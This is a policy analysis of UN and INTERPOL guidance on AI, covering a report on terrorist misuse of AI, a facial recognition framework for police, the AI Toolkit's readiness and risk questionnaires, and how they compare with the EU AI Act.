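Neither half of the test establishes a serious threat. UNICRI and UNCCT still recommend erring on the side of caution, citing the 9/11 Commission's warning against failures of imagination. That policy is defensible for people whose job is to prevent attacks, but it is based on the harm that could follow from underestimating the threat, not on evidence that the threat is serious. The same reasoning could justify preparing for almost anything. UNICRI and UNCCT partly guard against this by advising officials not to exaggerate the threat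 and warning that consultants and private companies may profit from alarm. The warning applies to Trend Micro, which sells security products and whose joint findings were the report's starting point.

UNICRI and UNCCT also suggest that terrorists may find it easier to abuse AI than to use it. This is plausible for simple tricks such as altering a road sign. They also cite a study which found that hacking 10–20% of vehicles at rush hour would make half of Manhattan virtually inaccessible, but a group that struggles with basic hacking is unlikely to manage that.

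The report includes figures from a poll of 27 experts from governments, industry, universities and international organisations. Twelve of them (44%) thought the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was "very likely", 15 (56%) thought it "somewhat likely", and none chose "unlikely".

The poll is weak evidence. UNICRI and UNCCT had assembled the participants to review and validate the report, so they were not a random or disinterested sample. Europol and Trend Micro, which had produced the 2020 report with UNICRI, both sent representatives, as did other security companies. The published result also has no time limit, so a single terrorist plot using AI, even fifty years from now, would make the "very likely" answers correct.

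The experts' scores for three fictional scenarios are more informative because they allow a comparison. On a scale from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely), a bombing scored highest, at 3.8. In that scenario, extremists use a fairly ordinary criminal service to buy passports with digitally blended photographs, which they use to cross borders. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a vaccine supply scored 3.1, and an assassination by a swarm of drones with facial recognition scored 2.8.

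Evidence from 2026 makes it more plausible that terrorists could use AI effectively. Anthropic found that attackers, including a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, had sustained attacks on multiple victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Europol describes online extortion communities in which cyberattacks, child exploitation and violent extremism overlap, so people with the skills may already be in contact with people who have the motives. This doesn't show that terrorists intend to use AI, but their lack of skill was the main reason to rate the threat as low in 2021, and that reason is much weaker now.

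## Guidance for police on facial recognition and AI

McCarthy is named as a lead author of a 2022 framework for police on facial recognition. UNICRI and INTERPOL followed it with the AI Toolkit, a broader guide to the kinds of AI that police use. Police are not legally required to follow either.

### The facial recognition framework

The World Economic Forum developed the framework with INTERPOL, UNICRI and the Netherlands police, and the partners published a draft in October 2021. In *Law Enforcement Agencies Develop Best Practices for Using Facial Recognition* (World Economic Forum, 2021), they argued that the debate about banning the technology had neglected practical matters such as how police buy the software and train its users.

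The final version, the World Economic Forum's *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition*, came out in November 2022. It lists seven "Lead Authors" in alphabetical order: McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, a face examiner from INTERPOL, a biometrics specialist from the Netherlands police, and three people from the Forum. McCarthy is listed as "Programme Officer" at the Centre. The list gives leaving dates for two of the others but not for him, so he had probably not yet moved to New York.

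Four organisations produced the text and consulted 64 outside participants. Like the 2020 report for INTERPOL, it is therefore better evidence of McCarthy's work than of his opinions.

The framework mainly covers searches that police make after a crime. An investigator has a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a cash machine's camera. Software converts the face into a mathematical template, compares it with a database of police photographs and returns a list of similar faces. Police should treat any match as a lead to investigate, since ageing, cosmetics or a different pose can change how a face looks.

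Someone must also decide how similar two faces have to be before the software reports a match. INCLO (2025), a network of civil liberties organisations, points out that the software produces many false matches if this threshold is too low and misses real ones if it is too high. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 of the faces it compares. A search of two million photographs would then return about 20 wrong people, whether or not the right person was in the database. A stricter threshold might reduce that to two, but the software would miss the right person more often.

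The framework describes how the Netherlands police deal with this. A trained examiner checks that the picture is good enough to search with, then compares the candidates by eye without knowing the background to the case. If the examiner finds a possible match, two more experts review it independently, and the most cautious conclusion is used if they disagree. If the examiner finds no possible match, another expert repeats the search. Detectives still have to look for other evidence.

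This is a careful procedure, but the three experts' mistakes may not be independent. The software picks the most similar faces from a very large number, so a wrong candidate may look remarkably like the suspect. If each expert had a 10% chance of accepting a wrong face, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be 1 in 1,000, but it could be close to 1 in 10 if they were all misled by the same resemblance.

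### The nine principles

The nine principles cover human rights, necessary and proportionate use, human oversight, system performance, error and bias, lawful collection of images, image integrity, training, and transparency. Under the detailed rules, police should explain in writing why they chose facial recognition over the alternatives. They should not search databases of pictures collected from the internet without a legal basis. If a search leads to an arrest, they should tell the person about the search unless that would compromise the investigation.

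Under the framework, police should not use face analysis to infer emotion, or facial recognition for "predictive analysis". This conflicts with McCarthy's 2019 suggestion that police might predict offenders from their expressions. He put his name to the stricter position, but the framework is a joint text, so it does not prove that he changed his mind.

The rules are looser for real-time facial recognition, which compares people on live video with a list of wanted faces. An independent authority should normally approve each use. In an emergency, senior officers may approve it themselves but must explain their decision to the authority within 24 hours. Expert review is the most important safeguard in an ordinary search, but in real-time use police may act on a match before an expert has checked it. The authors acknowledge that this greatly increases the risks.

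The technical definitions are not always reliable. The glossary reverses the meanings of biometric identification (searching for an unknown person among many) and biometric verification (checking whether someone is who they claim to be). It also defines accuracy as the percentage of correct results, which can be misleading. If police search for 1,000 people and only 50 are in the database, software that always returns "no match" is 95% accurate, even though it finds none of the 50. Police would need to know the rates of false matches and missed matches separately.

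### What the pilot tested

Six police agencies tried the framework in 2022: two from France and one each from Brazil, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. All except the Brazilian Federal Police already used facial recognition in their operations. The six agencies had four months to complete a questionnaire based on the principles and comment on it.

The agencies differed widely in their procedures and in the training they gave. They agreed that a trained person should review every result, but several were unsure how to tell the public about their use of the technology. They also needed more guidance on real-time systems.

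In the foreword, the four organisations say they wanted the framework to work in real policing, and add, "And it does." The pilot does not support such a confident claim. The organisers asked whether the questionnaire was useful and complete, but deliberately did not ask whether agencies complied with the principles. They also did not compare mistakes before and after an agency adopted it. The Netherlands police had helped to write the framework they were testing.

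An agency that completes the questionnaire can conclude that it complies, that it does not comply and why, that it does not comply but can improve, or that it does not comply and cannot do anything about it. A more basic limitation is that the framework does not require an agency to stop using the software even in the last case. The framework recommends publishing the result, which would at least let outsiders object.

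### The AI Toolkit

INTERPOL and UNICRI launched the toolkit in Singapore on 8 June 2023, with EU funding. It contains seven resources and a user guide (UNICRI, 2023). The main guidance is in an introduction, a set of principles and a roadmap for organising an agency. The practical tools are a readiness questionnaire, a risk questionnaire and a workbook of exercises. The seventh resource is a technical reference book.

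The February 2024 revision added examples showing what each question meant and how severe a harm might be, according to INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024). It also expanded the advice on writing an AI strategy and updated the legal and technical material.

Neither questionnaire names its authors. One documented link to McCarthy is that UNICRI lists *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, the 2020 report he and Eira prepared, among the toolkit's related documents. Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* describes the toolkit as based largely on the work of Cansu Canca, an ethicist at the university.

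The toolkit rests on five principles: lawfulness, minimization of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) explains that the organisations did not want to "reinvent the wheel". Officers already have to consider whether a search or the use of force is lawful, necessary and proportionate, so the toolkit has them apply the same tests to software. This is a sensible way to reach officers who know little about AI.

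One example is a program that scans confiscated devices for evidence of child sexual abuse. The agency should first identify whose privacy the program affects, including victims and anyone else who exchanged messages with the suspect. It should then check that the law allows the intrusion, the purpose is legitimate, the program is necessary for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would do. If the law provides no clear basis, the agency should not buy the program. It should stop scanning once the investigation closes.

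The second principle is to minimise harm rather than avoid it altogether, because INTERPOL and UNICRI accept that some harm can be justified. Critics and police may agree on this wording but disagree about which harms are justified.

UNICRI has also written guidance with UNCCT for a narrower audience. *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* covers uses of AI such as moderating extremist content and looking for signs of radicalisation, and the human rights problems these uses raise.

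### Measuring readiness

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) is for police chiefs and senior managers. They score 57 statements from 0 (untrue or don't know) to 4 (very true), in three groups: culture, people and expertise, and processes. The total for each group places the agency at one of five levels. At least two people should complete the questionnaire separately, and the more conservative result counts.

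The questions on processes are fairly demanding, covering whether the agency tests its systems, requires independent audits from suppliers and lets the public report problems. The questions on culture are much easier to answer favourably. Of the 18 statements, 11 are mainly about what the agency understands, is aware of, is prepared for or considers important. An agency that gave itself full marks on those and zero on the rest would score 44 out of 72, enough for Level 4.

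The levels also mix up how responsibly a force approaches AI with how much it uses. The description of Level 4 includes a "significant leap" to complex uses of AI such as surveillance and facial recognition, and Level 5 includes widespread use. A force that studied facial recognition carefully and decided against it would fit neither description, even though that might have been the most responsible decision.

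### Buying a face-matching tool

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) has 24 pairs of questions for the team in charge of a particular AI system. In each pair, the team scores how likely a problem is to cause harm, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and how serious the harm would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). Multiplying the two scores gives the risk, which is low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6), high (8 to 12) or extreme (15 to 25).

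A hypothetical city police force wants to buy software that compares faces from security cameras with its custody photographs. The table uses four of the real questions, with invented scores. After the first assessment, the force introduces safeguards and scores the risks again, as the instructions recommend.

| Question | First score | Safeguard | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Will inaccuracies harm people? | 3 × 4 = 12 (high) | Two examiners check each match, and detectives need other evidence before an arrest | 1 × 4 = 4 (medium) |
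| 9. Will the tool limit users' ability to decide independently? | 4 × 3 = 12 (high) | Examiners learn about over-reliance on software and do not see the case file | 2 × 3 = 6 (medium) |
| 14. Will a lack of public awareness cause harm? | 5 × 2 = 10 (high) | The force publishes its use of the tool and tells suspects about searches | 1 × 2 = 2 (low) |
| 16. Will poor training data lead to discrimination? | 2 × 4 = 8 (high) | The force buys only software that outsiders have tested on different demographic groups | 1 × 4 = 4 (medium) |

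The safeguards help, but three of the four risks are still medium. According to the instructions, the force should reduce every risk to low before accepting it. That is impossible for question 4 as long as the force considers a wrongful arrest "severe", because a severity of 4 gives a score of at least 4 even when the likelihood is 1. The force would have to make wrongful arrests less harmful, perhaps by releasing people quickly, or give up the purchase.

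Taken literally, the questionnaire could rule out almost any tool that might lead to a serious miscarriage of justice. INTERPOL and UNICRI probably did not intend this, since they present facial recognition as useful when experts review the results.

An agency can avoid the problem by changing its scores. If the force rated discrimination from poor training data as 1 × 3 at the start, instead of 2 × 4, the risk would fall from high to low even though the force had added no safeguards. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. A "moderate" harm is significant but fairly easy to recover from with the right corrective action, and a project team could convince itself that a night in a cell fits this definition. The team may also have spent months on the purchase, which could give it a reason to score the risk low.

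Likelihood is difficult to score too, because it depends on the period the force considers. If one search in 5,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, any single search is very unlikely to cause one, but a force that runs 10,000 searches a year should expect about two and has an 86% chance of at least one. Under the instructions, each team chooses its own timeframe, so two forces could give the same software very different scores.

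The questionnaire is still useful as a list of things to think about. Questions 22 to 24 cover whether officers and the people affected can challenge a result, and whether anyone harmed can obtain redress, points a buyer could easily forget. The scores would be more credible if someone outside the project assigned them. INTERPOL and UNICRI suggest independent audits, but only as one possible response to a risk.

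### AI-POL and the evidence of uptake

The follow-up programme is AI-POL, a three-year project that UNICRI and INTERPOL run with European Commission funding. At the launch in November 2024, the United Nations (2024) said the project aimed to help police adopt AI effectively while protecting human rights and public trust. The fifth global meeting on AI for law enforcement opened on 15 June 2026. In material for the opening, the EU Global Threats programme (2026) still described approaches around the world as fragmented and often too general for police work.

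The EU Global Threats programme also lists four results of AI-POL: participating agencies understand their weaknesses better, the wider police community has developed strategies based on readiness assessments, two agencies know more about engaging the public, and the public is more aware of responsible AI in policing. These are worded as achievements but read like project aims. All except the strategies concern awareness and understanding, which may not change what officers do.

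There is better evidence that police have encountered the toolkit. Northeastern University says that thousands of officers have trained with it and that Canca led a session for 60 American police chiefs. But the university is promoting its own researcher's work, and attendance does not show that any force rejected a bad product or made fewer wrongful arrests afterwards.

The facial recognition framework may have more influence through technical standards than through a questionnaire. UNICRI's *Proposed Law Enforcement Principles on the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that a forthcoming international standard for biometric systems would include some of the partners' recommendations. Police could then require suppliers to meet the standard in their contracts.

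### Voluntary guidance or a ban

The main objection to both sets of guidance is that a police force cannot reliably oversee itself. The force chooses whether to use a questionnaire, fills it in and decides what to do about the answers. UNICRI acknowledges this, stating that national authorities "retain full autonomy" over their use of AI.

Some critics also argue that certain uses are unacceptable however carefully police manage them. San Francisco, Oakland and Boston have banned facial recognition by city agencies. In 2021 the UN's human rights office repeated calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities could show that it was accurate, did not discriminate and protected privacy. One of its concerns was that governments could track people systematically and discourage them from protesting. More accurate software would not remove that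 concern and could make it worse, because it would make people easier to track.

McCarthy and his co-authors argue that police can balance investigating crime with protecting rights, and that their framework can minimise wrongful arrests if police implement it "strictly". But voluntary guidance gives nobody the power to insist on strict implementation. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) adds that regulation struggles to keep up with AI, so police need to pay attention to the technology's effects in the meantime. This lag is a good reason to have guidance, but it does not justify doing without laws.

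The framework calls for legislation that specifies which crimes justify facial recognition, and for oversight bodies with enforcement powers. On searches after a crime, it therefore differs less from many critics' views than it appears to. The main dispute is over live surveillance, which the framework would allow in exceptional cases.

The EU's AI Act sets similar limits on live surveillance, but they are binding. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

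The Act's 24-hour rule for emergencies is stricter than the framework's. Police must request authorisation from a court or an independent authority within that time. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Under the framework, senior officers only have to inform the authority and justify what they did.

The Act is more permissive about searches after a crime. It classifies the software as high-risk, under rules that start later than the bans. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but they do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exception could cover much of the everyday work the framework describes, such as identifying a thief from a cash machine's camera.

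The Act generally requires two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt police where it considers this disproportionate. Where police are exempt, the framework's recommendation of a second expert would be stricter than the law, but they would not have to follow it.
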